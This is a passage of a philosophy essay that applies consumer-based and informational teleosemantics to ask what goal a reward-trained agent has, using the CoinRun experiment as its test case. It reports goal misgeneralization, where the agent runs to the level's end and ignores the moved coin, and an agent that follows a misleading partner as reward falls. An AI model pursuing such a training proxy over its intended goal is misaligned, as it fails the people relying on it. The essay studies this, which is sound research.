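# What a Trained Agent's Goal Is, According to Consumer-Based and Informational Teleosemantics

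## The question, the terms and a test case

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing neurons, comes to be about something else. On these theories, what a state represents depends on functions, which come from a history of selection or learning. Philosophers developed the theories for animals and people, but a neural network trained by reward also has such a history, and researchers often describe these networks as having goals, sometimes the wrong ones. Teleosemantics should therefore have implications for which goal a given network has. A small, well-known experiment is a good test case.

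### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents handle levels they did not see in training. A character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles, and hitting one ends the level. The agent earns reward only by touching the coin. If nothing ends it sooner, the level ends after 1,000 time steps.

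Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on this game and then moved the coin. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022, and its agents are tiny by current standards, but the experiment is still useful because so little about its setup is hidden. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Touching it gave a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else gave any reward. An earlier version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), reports that training used 100,000 levels, each built by a program from a random seed, and ran for 200 million time steps.

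By the end of training, the agent reliably reached the coin. The test levels placed the coin at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When it did pick up the coin, it was mostly by accident.

The clearest figures come from a replication. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent on the same number of levels and steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. That looks like a passable score until one sees the comparison: a crude policy that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50%. Many coins simply lie on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the extra 3.63 points plausibly reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and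 lava and at not getting stuck. In one level they show, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. (Their paper promotes a method of their own that scores higher, but the figures for the ordinary agent do not depend on it.)

Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and, as a control, made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which is strong evidence that the sight of the coin was not guiding it. In such an episode, as the recordings on their page *coinrun videos* show, the agent reaches the far end, time runs out, and the reward is zero.

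The coin may, however, have had a weak influence on the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that treats the coin as invisible would miss it, and their agent missed it less often than that. Still, the agent's behaviour was plainly not organised around the coin.

### Four candidates for the agent's goal

What, then, was the agent's goal? There are four candidates, and each has some claim from training.

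- The coin. This is the intended goal, the outcome the designers wanted, and touching it was the only event that ever produced reward.
- The end of the level. This is a proxy, an outcome that went with the intended goal in training but can come apart from it. It is also where the agent goes once the coin has moved. The proxy has finer versions, such as moving right or reaching a tall wall, and Langosco and colleagues ran a further test to separate those two.
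- A pixel pattern. The network has no contact with coins or walls. It receives an image, and a certain arrangement of coloured pixels came just before every reward.
- The reward signal. This is the number that training worked to increase.

In the training levels, a successful run produced all four together. The coin and the end of the level are distal, meaning farther from the network along the causal chain, and the pixels are proximal, meaning right at its input. The reward signal is calculated outside the network and is not part of this chain.

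The machine-learning papers answer the question by looking at behaviour. Koch and colleagues borrow the "intentional stance" from philosophy, on which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. By that standard, the agent's goal is the end of the level rather than the coin, because the end of the level predicts its behaviour much better. Koch and colleagues do not assume that the agent explicitly represents this goal, and Shah and colleagues do not require an inner representation either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) equates a goal with a reward function, a mathematical rule that assigns numbers to what happens in the game.

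These are reasonable definitions for people who want to predict and prevent bad behaviour, but they leave open whether anything inside the network is about the end of the level, or about anything at all. The answer can't be inferred from the training objective either. The essay *Utility ≠ Reward* illustrates this with two products of optimisation: a bottle cap, which pursues nothing, and humans, who pursue goals that differ from what evolution optimised them for. A trained agent might resemble either of these, or neither.

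### Content and direction of fit

Teleosemantics takes up the question about the inside. The content of a representation is what it is about. A thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms, and a theory of content has to explain why it is about those and not about pigs or the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the problem of why a state has any content at all from the problem of why it has the particular content it has. Both problems arise for a network, but most of the philosophical debate has been about the second.

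We can specify a representation's content by giving the conditions under which it is true or satisfied. According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), a representation divides the ways the world could be into those that make it true and those that do not. The belief that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if he did and false otherwise, which is its truth condition. Desires are neither true nor false, but they have satisfaction conditions, which are parallel. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it to be.

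The two kinds of state differ in what should change when the state and the world don't match. Ruth Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses a grocery list as an example. A shopper has to make the contents of the bag match the list, but someone using the same list as an inventory has to make the list match the bag, and if they differ, the list is wrong. The example descends from Elizabeth Anscombe's story, which Sobel and Copp (2001) retell in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, of a man shopping with a list and a detective who tries to write down what the man buys. Millikan calls a representation directive if the world should come to match it and descriptive if it should match the world as it is. She thinks some representations are both at once.

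The same contrast can be drawn between the mechanism that makes a representation, called its producer, and the mechanism that uses it, called its consumer. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the producer of a descriptive representation has the job of making a sign that matches some state of affairs, so that the consumer can do its own task. With a directive representation, the consumer has the job of acting so that the world comes to match the sign.

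In the sense relevant to teleosemantics, a goal is the content of a directive representation. So the claim that the CoinRun agent's goal is the coin means that some state of the network has the satisfaction condition that the agent touches the coin. This is stronger than the claim that the network can detect coins. A network could contain a state that is active whenever a coin is on the screen, and so perhaps describes a coin as present, without containing anything that directs the agent towards coins.

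### Error and function

Any theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, because beliefs can be false and goals can go unmet. This is surprisingly hard to do by appealing only to causes.

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. Intuitively, Joan is mistaken, but the theory cannot count her belief as false. A fox has now caused the state, so the state cannot mean "cat". At best it means "cat or small fox", which makes her belief true. Any other apparent error would also add an alternative to the content and so count as correct, which is why philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The same problem would arise for a coin detector in a network. If a yellow patch of scenery ever set it off, the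 theory would imply that it had been a detector of coins or yellow patches all along.

Goals raise the same problem in reverse. To say that an agent failed, or that it succeeded at the wrong goal, we need a standard other than what it actually brings about. If the content of a directive state were whatever the state brings about, the CoinRun agent jumping against the far wall would have succeeded by definition, and so would an animal that sets out for water and dies on the way.

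One repair is to count only the causes that operate when conditions are good. This requires a definition of good conditions that doesn't assume what the state means. Teleosemantics gets its standard from functions, because a thing can have a function it fails to perform.

An etiological function is an effect of a thing, or of earlier things of its type, that explains why selection favoured or retained it. The usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because ancestral hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by doing it, which is why there are hearts today. Doctors find the noise useful, but it does not explain why animals have hearts. On Millikan's rough definition, a thing can have a function in two ways. It can be a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and exist because they performed it. Or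 it can inherit a function from the device that produced it, if that device normally does its own job by making such things.

On this notion of function, a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, because its history has not changed. Nor does a trait have to perform its function often. Papineau points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilisation is still their function. Both points apply to content, so a state can have a content that is often false or a goal that is rarely achieved.

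A trait can also have a chain of functions. The heart pumps, which circulates oxygen, which keeps the animal alive, and selection favoured all of these effects. Following the philosopher Karen Neander, Papineau singles out pumping as the heart's specific function, because the later effects can fail even when the heart works properly, for example if the lungs are damaged. CoinRun has a similar chain, from moving right to touching the coin to getting the reward, and it will matter which step counts as the function.

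Several teleosemanticists hold that functions can arise from learning within one lifetime as well as from natural selection. Whether training a neural network qualifies is a separate dispute.

### How reward changes a policy network

The CoinRun agent is a policy network, a neural network that takes an observation, here the image on the screen, and outputs a probability for each available action. Langosco and colleagues' network had no memory of earlier images, so each choice depended only on the current one. The network's response to an image depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. The weights start out more or less random, and training changes them.

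The basic rule for changing them by reward is the policy-gradient update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T} G_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t), \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and the arrow means that the new values replace the old. Time steps are counted by $t$, from 0 to the last step $T$ of the episode (one play of a level). At step $t$ the network received observation $o_t$ and the agent took action $a_t$, which the network had assigned probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the direction to nudge the weights to make that action more probable given that observation. The return $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards, where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later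 rewards count for less. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the change.

Suppose the agent touches the coin 200 steps after some jump. Langosco and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so the return for that jump is $10 \times 0.999^{200}$, or about 8.2. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to jump when it sees similar images. It does the same for every other action on the way to the coin, whether or not the action helped. If the agent hits a monster instead, all the returns are zero and this basic rule changes nothing. Over millions of steps, actions that tend to lead to the coin become more likely than those that do not.

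Langosco and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a refinement of the rule. It replaces $G_t$ with an estimate of how much better or worse the outcome was than expected, so a death can make the actions before it less likely. It also limits how far one update can shift the policy. Reward plays the same role as in the original rule.

In the formula, reward appears only in $G_t$, which scales the change to the weights. It does not appear in $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$, which is all that the network computes when the agent acts, and it is not normally one of the network's inputs. In CoinRun, the network does not even receive an image of what happens after the agent touches the coin, because touching it ends the level and the next image comes from a new one. Once training stops, switching off the reward calculation would not change the agent's behavior.

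Textbooks blur this when they speak of an agent that "receives" reward. Butlin's (2022) account of reinforcement learning for philosophers, *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes reward as a signal to the learning system. That system includes the procedure that adjusts the weights as well as the policy network. Some agents do receive their reward as input. Shah and colleagues describe one, in a three-dimensional world, whose observations include its past reward. It had learned to follow a partner around a set of coloured spheres. When they swapped in a partner that took the wrong route, the agent kept following it even as its reward fell further below zero.

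### Where the two branches part

Both main branches of teleosemantics accept the picture of content and function above, but they disagree about whose functions fix the content. According to consumer-based teleosemantics, which Millikan developed, content depends chiefly on what the consumer of a representation must do and what must hold for it to succeed in the usual way. According to informational teleosemantics, the view of Fred Dretske and of Neander, content is what the producer has the function of indicating or responding to. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are food often enough. For Millikan, the state in the frog's visual system represents food, because the prey-catching mechanism needed to find food there. For Neander, it represents something small, dark and moving, because the visual system evolved to respond to those features. To apply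 the consumer-based view to the CoinRun agent, we would ask what the parts of the network that drive its actions had to achieve in training, and what had to be true of the level for them to achieve it. To apply the informational view, we would ask which features of the level, or of the image, training shaped the network to respond to.

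## Millikan's account: content fixed by what the user of a representation needs

A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers that hear the slap take cover. The slap helps them only if they react, and reacting wastes time and energy unless danger is approaching. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* uses this case to introduce Millikan's theory. On this theory, the slap means that danger is approaching because that is what had to be true for taking cover to benefit beavers. The meaning does not depend on what startled the beaver that slapped, which may have been a falling branch.

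### From cooperation to a mapping rule

The theory applies only where one mechanism makes a state, another uses it, and selection has fitted the two to each other. The mechanisms can be in different animals, as with the beavers, or in the same animal, as with an eye and a tongue. Each needs the other in order to do its own job, and Millikan (2014), in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, describes them as "selected or tuned to cooperate with one another".

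Given such a pair, we first ask what function the consumer has in the etiological sense, which Millikan calls its "proper function". The function of the beavers' response to the slap is to get them away from danger. We then ask how consumers of this type performed their function on the occasions when they succeeded. Millikan calls the answer a Normal explanation, with a capital N to mark a technical term, and the conditions it has to mention are Normal conditions.

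Her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* gives a more exact definition, which Kingsbury quotes in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*. The explanation that counts is the least detailed one in which the mechanism's structure, conditions that held in as many of the past successes as possible, and the laws of nature together imply that the mechanism does its job. For the heart, this explanation includes a closed circuit of blood vessels and regular electrical impulses, but not where the impulses come from.

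A Normal condition need not be a usual one (most sperm never meet an egg). It also need not be necessary or sufficient for success, and Kingsbury shows that this matters. Suppose someone wrongly expects rain and takes an umbrella, which then keeps off the spray from a burst water pipe. The belief was false, but it helped to satisfy the desire to stay dry. Someone tied to a railway track can have entirely true beliefs about the situation and still not survive the train. A theory that equates a belief's truth condition with whatever success requires gets the first case wrong, and a theory that equates it with whatever guarantees success gets the second wrong. Millikan asks only what figures in the standard explanation of past successes. Beliefs that there is coffee in a mug have helped people get coffee because there was coffee in the mug, so that is what such a belief is about, even if a synthetic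 drink would occasionally do as well.

But hearts have Normal conditions too, and they are not about anything. On Millikan's account, this is because they are not part of a system of alternatives that correspond to different states of the world. Her main example of such a system is the honeybee dance.

A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight. On the vertical comb, the angle between the straight part of the dance and the upward direction matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer straight run means a greater distance. If $\alpha$ is the angle, measured clockwise, $\tau$ the duration of the run and $\sigma$ the compass bearing of the sun, the correspondence is roughly

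$$(\alpha, \tau) \;\longmapsto\; \text{nectar at bearing } \sigma + \alpha \text{ and distance } d(\tau)$$

where $d$ increases with $\tau$. With the sun due south, at 180°, a run 40° clockwise from vertical corresponds to nectar at a bearing of 220°. Turn the run by another 30°, and the corresponding place swings 30° around the hive.

This is a mapping rule, a rule that pairs each possible representation with a possible state of affairs. There are endlessly many others, such as one that pairs every dance with the spot at the same distance in the opposite direction. On Millikan's theory, the correct rule is the one that explains the success of the consumers, which here are the mechanisms in the watching bees that turn a dance into a flight. Those mechanisms have persisted because the flights they produced reached nectar often enough, and the flights reached nectar when the dance and the nectar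 stood in the relation above. A dance is false if the rule pairs it with a place that has no nectar.

Kingsbury defends this talk of mapping against the charge that it revives the old idea of thoughts as pictures. The theory requires only that the relations among the dances have the same pattern as the relations among the locations. This requirement is purely mathematical, so the dance need not resemble a meadow. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, goes further and argues that functions alone fix content, with no contribution from the matching of patterns. He seems to be right about how the theory selects one rule from the many available, since only the history of success can do that. But the system of alternatives does help with new representations, and it also matters for goals.

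Any theory that defines content by history must explain how new representations can have content. Millikan's answer is that they inherit their functions from the mechanisms that produce them. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism whose function is to match the background and so hide the animal from predators. If the chameleon sits on a surface that no chameleon has ever sat on, the resulting pattern still has the function of hiding it. The same is true of a bee's dance at an angle that no bee has used before. Kingsbury imagines being the first person ever to believe that there is play-dough stuck to a computer mouse. Although the belief is new, the mechanisms that form beliefs have a history, and the rule that made earlier beliefs useful applies to this one too.

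### What the frog's state is about

Much of the debate about teleosemantics has focused on the frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things. In the wild these are typically flies or other insects. Frogs also snap at lead pellets when offered them, and a frog that swallows enough pellets is harmed.

On Millikan's view, the state that the visual system passes to the prey-catching mechanism is about food. That mechanism exists because earlier ones like it fed frogs, which they did only when the tongue landed on something nourishing. The prey's smallness, darkness and movement did not provide the nourishment. A pellet is also small, dark and moving, but swallowing pellets does not help explain why frogs snap. So when a pellet triggers the state, the state is false, even though the frog's eyes, nerves and tongue are working as well as ever.

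The definition of a Normal explanation also shows why the content is food rather than flies. A Normal explanation must cite conditions that were uniform over as many successes as possible, and some of the frogs' meals were beetles or moths. The content should perhaps be narrowed to "food small enough to swallow", since the tongue can't bring in larger animals, even nourishing ones. Either way the content is something distal, as nectar is, rather than light on the retina. Millikan (2002), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, a commentary on a psychological theory of perception and action, holds that even the most primitive representations are mostly of distal affairs.

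The definition may include too much in a state's content. A frog can't snap without oxygen in its blood, and its tongue would miss if gravity suddenly changed, so the frog's state might also count as being about oxygen and gravity. The restriction to the least detailed explanation rules out gravity, which, as Artiga notes, appears only in the complete one. Oxygen remains a problem because Artiga, following Millikan's 1984 book, includes the oxygen supply in even the least detailed explanation of how a heart works.

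The mapping rule does better. In a 1989 passage quoted by Kingsbury, Millikan writes that represented conditions "vary, depending on the form of the representation". The frog's visual system produces one state when prey is to the left and another when prey is to the right, and it should produce neither when there is no prey. Oxygen is present in all of these cases, so no particular state maps onto it. It is a background condition for using the whole system of representations.

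Conditions that come and go cause more trouble. The snaps that helped frogs to survive were ones where the food was free of dangerous infection and no crow was nearby to eat the frog. Critics object that the frog's state should therefore mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby", and hardly anyone wants to attribute that thought to a frog.

The crow is easier to exclude than the infection. If the job of the prey-catching mechanism is to get food into the frog, a snap that brings in a fly has done that job, even if a crow eats the frog a second later. The same answer works for infection if the job is to deliver food and not to keep the frog healthy. So the reply depends on a fairly narrow description of the consumer's function, and that description needs a justification that does not already assume what the state means.

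Even then, some conditions remain that could have spoiled the snap, such as a gust of wind that carried the fly away. Millikan's definition requires the least detailed explanation but also a deduction without gaps, and these requirements are in tension because a deduction with literally no gaps would have to rule out every possible obstacle. Ordinary biological explanations don't do this, and Millikan needs the ordinary standard. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that none of the existing theories solves the general problem of indeterminate content, and develops a version of teleosemantics meant to do so. Still, the objection gives no reason to think that the frog's state is about pellets or dark specks. It shows that the theory's answer, for a trained network as much as for a frog, is only as precise as the description of what the consumer is for.

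### Why goals need a different rule

The discussion so far concerns descriptive content, which is found by looking for the condition that explains a representation's past successes. An agent's goal is instead the result that its desire has the job of producing. An animal's desire for water, for example, has led to drinking when water was within reach, the animal could walk to it, and the animal was right about where it was. These conditions explain how the desire did its job, but none of them is what the animal wants, which is to drink.

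For directive representations, Millikan uses the consumer's function itself to fix content. In her 1995 paper on pushmi-pullyu representations, she defines a representation as directive when it has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they produce its satisfaction condition. She compares such a representation to a blueprint. She notes that this definition takes the satisfaction condition for granted, but *Naturalizing Intentionality* explains where it comes from. The satisfaction condition is the state of affairs that the representation has the function of guiding a cooperating mechanism to bring about. A mapping rule again pairs different representations with different outcomes.

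Because the satisfaction condition depends on function, a desire can have one that nobody ever brings about. Millikan mentions the desire to square the circle, which is impossible to satisfy, and the desire that it rain tomorrow, which people have no normal means of satisfying. The mechanisms that produce these desires have often enough produced desires that people could fulfil, and the rule that gives the successful desires their satisfaction conditions also applies to the others.

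Having a function is not enough for having a goal in this sense. The stomach has the function of digesting food, and the blink reflex has the function of keeping sand out of the eye, yet Millikan denies that either is about anything. She says a purpose involves aboutness only when something represents it explicitly, which requires that other representations in the same system could have represented other purposes instead. A bee's dance directs watching bees to one place, and a slightly different dance would have directed them to another. The stomach has no such system of alternative representations. Showing that training selected an agent for reaching coins therefore would not yet show that the agent represents reaching coins as a goal.

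Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets a stricter test. She distinguishes directive representations from what she calls triggers, states that reliably bring about one specific behaviour. A motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle more likely to contract when it fires, but according to Ward it does not represent a command to contract. A directive representation must contribute to an outcome in a way that is separable from any particular behaviour, so that the system can reach the same outcome by different routes when conditions change. Ward concludes that we should attribute directive content much more sparingly. Her test is a useful check on Millikan's because it requires that describing a state as representing a goal explain something that describing it as a mere cause would not.

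### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan does not think that simple animals have separate beliefs and desires. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call has the function of getting the chicks to come and eat, so it has directive content. It can do this in the Normal way only if there is food where the hen is, so it also has descriptive content. The chicks act directly on the call, without first forming a belief about where the food is, consulting a desire to eat, and working out what to do.

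Millikan calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end. The two contents of one state usually differ:

| Representation | What it describes | What it directs |
|---|---|---|
| Hen's food call | There is food here now | The chicks come here and eat |
| Bee dance | There is nectar at a certain place | The watching bees fly there and collect it |
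| Frog's prey state | There is food at a certain spot | The frog catches and swallows it |
| Human intention | The person will do a certain thing | The person does that thing |

The last row is an exception, because an intention describes and directs the same thing. Someone who has decided to travel on Tuesday can use one inner state both to guide the trip and to plan the rest of the week. Millikan suggests that there would have been no advantage in evolving a second state that duplicated the first.

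A pushmi-pullyu representation is more primitive than a combination of a belief and a desire. A pure description is useless without a goal, and a pure goal without information about the world, so an animal that has either must already be able to draw practical inferences. Millikan thinks pushmi-pullyu representations are extremely common. In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), which Artiga quotes, she finds them even in chemical messengers in the bloodstream, and adds that "there is intentionality here in the sort of way zero is a number".

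Artiga argues that this account necessarily makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu representation, one with both descriptive and directive content. He starts from a definition on which a state is a representation only if a producer has the function of making it when some condition holds, and a consumer has the function of producing some effect in response. An explanation of how the consumer succeeded will always mention some condition, so every representation has descriptive content. Every representation is also supposed to get its consumer to produce some effect, and if that is enough for directive content, every representation has directive content too. There could then be no pure beliefs or pure desires, and the theory could not explain how these evolved from something simpler, although that explanation was one of the main reasons for accepting it.

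An obvious objection is that a belief is not tied to any one effect. Someone who believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet may use the belief to stay dry, or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. Artiga replies that we can identify the condition that explains the consumer's successes only if we specify which effects count as successes. So the belief is always supposed to help produce some set of effects, however broad, and it directs its consumer to produce them.

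In a later response, Millikan writes that Artiga's conclusions rest on misunderstandings of her position, and that he omits central features of it that are incompatible with his argument. Her earlier texts also give grounds for resisting his argument. On her account, directive content requires a rule that pairs each representation with an outcome it guides the consumer to bring about, so a set of effects is not enough. No such rule covers the umbrella belief, because what the belief helps to bring about depends on which desire it combines with. Artiga's definition also makes every representation descriptive, because it requires a producer that responds to some condition. Millikan instead holds that the job of the mechanisms that form desires is to produce desires whose fulfilment would benefit the animal.

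These replies seem to work for beliefs and sophisticated desires, but they are less convincing for a state like thirst. The body produces thirst when it is short of water, and drinking helps partly because of that shortage, so thirst may well describe the shortage as well as direct the animal to drink. Artiga could therefore be right about many simple states without being right about all representations. If he were right about all of them, anything in a network that described a coin as present would automatically direct something too, though not necessarily touching the coin.

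### Papineau on desire

Papineau also defines content in terms of the consumer. If a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end $E$ responds to a representation $R$ with behaviour $B$, then $R$ represents the condition $C$ that ensures that $B$ causes $E$. Vervet monkeys, for instance, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Looking up is an appropriate way to avoid being caught if there is an eagle, so the call that prompts it means that there is an eagle, even if clouds and aeroplanes often set off the call.

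The end $E$ could simply be survival and reproduction, but in animals with desires it is more specific. Papineau treats a desire as a kind of consumer, a mechanism whose purpose is to achieve a particular result, such as getting water, sex or social esteem. The content of the desire is the result it was selected to produce. The purpose of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and that purpose is fulfilled once the water is there, even if a faulty stomach prevents the water from doing any good.

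Beliefs then get their content from the desires they serve. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets out for a stream it believes to be full. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way. Its desire for water is satisfied, but its belief has not done its job, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to there being water in the stream.

For most purposes, Millikan and Papineau agree about what a desire is for, but they differ over what a state needs in order to count as one. Millikan treats a desire as a representation that other mechanisms use, and she requires a mapping rule. Papineau requires only a state with the right selected effect, so a simple agent can meet his requirements more easily.

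Both have to deal with the fact that a desire has many selected effects. Kingsbury discusses Papineau's example of the desire to eat something sweet. In the past this desire led people to eat sweet things, which in their environment contained sugar. The sugar gave them energy and helped them to survive and have children. Because the benefit came from the sugar and the sweet taste merely accompanied it, it is hard to explain why the desire is for sweetness and not for sugar. Yet most people would say that sugarless candy satisfies the desire.

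Kingsbury answers on Millikan's behalf that the digestive system benefits from the sugar but does not use the desire as a representation. The mechanisms that draw inferences and cause behaviour do use it, combining it with beliefs about what is sweet and where to find it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor suspected that this kind of answer is circular. He asked how Millikan could know that the desire has the function of getting sweet things without first looking at what the desire is for. Kingsbury replies that looking at the content may be the easiest way to find out the function, but history, not content, determines what the function is, whether or not anyone can discover the details of that history.

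That is a good reply to Fodor. But her answer to the original question relies on the person having beliefs about sweetness. An animal whose craving leads directly to eating has no such beliefs, so something else about the mechanism or its history would have to determine whether the craving is for sweetness or for sugar.

### The rule for goals

Millikan's theory also gives a role to natural information, though her emphasis on the consumer makes this easy to miss. Nicholas Shea objected that the theory defines content by the conditions under which the outputs succeed and bypasses the inputs. Millikan replied that simple representational systems rely on natural information, meaning signs in the environment that are reliable within some limited area. Certain tracks may be a sign of quail in one wood and of pheasants in the next. In a review of *Varieties of Meaning*, Shea (2008) credits her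 with working this theory of information out in detail. But she denies that we need to mention such information when we explain an action's success by the truth of the representation behind it.

In Millikan's theory, the producer of a representation also has a function, which is to meet the standard set by the consumer's needs. A bee's dance must come from a mechanism whose function is to make dances match the location of nectar, and a desire must come from a mechanism whose function is to form desires that would be good for the animal if fulfilled.

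Applied to a trained agent, and assuming for now that training can give its parts functions, Millikan's account yields this rule. A state $R$ of the agent has the outcome $G$ as a goal if it meets the following conditions:

- One mechanism in the agent produces $R$, another uses $R$ to guide what the agent does, and training has fitted the two to each other.
- The producer could have made other states in place of $R$, and a single rule pairs each of these states with an outcome. It pairs $R$ with $G$.
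- Training retained the arrangement because states of this kind guided the consumer to bring about the outcomes that the rule pairs with them.

On Papineau's more permissive version, $G$ is the agent's goal if training retained $R$ because $R$ brought about $G$, where $G$ is the specific result that $R$ has the job of producing. On both versions, the outcome the agent reaches after training does not determine its goal. Neither do the conditions that allowed it to succeed during training, such as a clear path or a coin beside a wall, though they bear on what the agent's states describe.

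## Dretske's and Neander's accounts: content fixed by what a detector was selected to respond to

Fred Dretske's theory of content starts from devices like a simple thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. The bend depends on the temperature, so it carries information about the temperature whether or not anything uses it. Dretske starts with this reliable correlation and then asks what more it takes for the strip to represent something, whereas Millikan would start with what the heating system needs from the strip.

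### Indication

Dretske's name for this way of carrying information is indication. His early analysis of it relied on the background knowledge of whoever receives the information, which is no help in explaining how anything comes to have knowledge in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the version that replaced it. A state of type $R$ indicates a condition of type $C$ if and only if $C$ really does hold and

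$$P(C \mid R) = 1 \quad \text{(given certain channel conditions)}$$

Channel conditions are background circumstances that keep the connection reliable. For the thermostat, they include the strip being free of rust and out of direct sunlight. While they hold, a given bend in the strip guarantees a given temperature.

It follows that nothing can indicate falsely. If the sun warms the strip while the room is cold, the strip doesn't indicate the room's temperature at all on this definition. Beliefs and perceptions can be false, so they must be something more than indicators. Dretske therefore defined a representation as a state that has the function of indicating something. The strip has the function of indicating the room's temperature because engineers put it in the thermostat to do that. When the sun warms it in a cold room, it fails to perform this function and so misrepresents the temperature.

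A probability of one is a demanding standard. If nine in ten of the small, dark, moving things near a pond are food for frogs, the frog's visual state makes food likely but does not indicate food. We could add "no inedible specks nearby" to the channel conditions, but with enough such additions almost anything could indicate almost anything else, and it is hard to find a principled place to stop. Millikan's theory avoids this difficulty because it needs only a match that held often enough to benefit the consumer. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. Butlin's restatement of Dretske's account requires only a correlation. A trained network is more likely to meet this weaker condition, since few of its inner states are likely to guarantee anything about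 the game.

### How learning recruits an indicator

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske also applied the idea to the problem of what a person's desires and intentions are left to explain if physiology can explain their movements. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, introduces the problem with the example of someone raising an arm to turn on a computer. Physiology can presumably explain why the arm moved, even if nobody yet knows the details.

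Dretske separates two questions about a movement. The first is why it happened just now, which some event in the nervous system explains. The second is why the nervous system is set up so that this kind of event produces this kind of movement. Dretske thought the answer to the second could mention what an inner state indicates.

Butlin illustrates the account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Before any learning, the bird's visual system already goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, some of them are red pellets, and the pellets taste good. This strengthens the connection between the visual state and pecking, until the bird picks out red pellets and eats them. The case meets three conditions:

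- A type of inner state correlates with some feature of the environment, here the presence of red pellets.
- The animal learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
- The correlation is part of the reason why it learns this.

The last condition matters most. If the visual state had correlated with shadows instead of pellets, pecking in that state would not have produced anything tasty, and the connection would not have formed. So the correlation between the state and pellets helps explain why the state controls the bird's pecking. Learning has recruited the state to cause pecking because it indicates pellets, and this gives the state the function of indicating them. Dretske is willing to call the result a belief that red pellets are present. If the bird later pecks at a red bead, its belief is false.

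Dretske at one stage held that only creatures capable of learning could have states with determinate content. By 1988 he seems to have dropped that requirement, but he still thought that a state's content can explain behaviour only if the animal learned the connection between the two. On this view, a frog's prey state might have a content, but that content would not explain why the frog snaps, because the connection evolved and was not learned by the frog.

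If training counts as learning, the CoinRun agent is more like the bird than the frog. But the bird had a working pellet detector before it learned anything about pellets, whereas a network that starts with random weights has no real detectors, so the same updates have to build the detector and connect it to the actions. The third condition could still hold, even though this isn't literally recruitment. If activity in some unit happens to correlate with coins, and the agent does well when that unit makes it jump, the updates will tend to strengthen the connection between the unit and jumping, partly because of the correlation.

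The example doesn't settle what the bird's visual state represents. During learning, the state occurred with red pellets, but it also occurred with small, red, round things, and if it represents those, it is not mistaken when a bead triggers it. Dretske himself recognized this problem in the case of a bacterium that steers using tiny magnets. Neander's theory is more helpful with this problem.

### Neander's response functions

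A standard objection to any theory on which states have the function of carrying information is that functions are effects, while the information a state carries depends on what caused it. Functions are effects because selection can favour a trait only through what it does.

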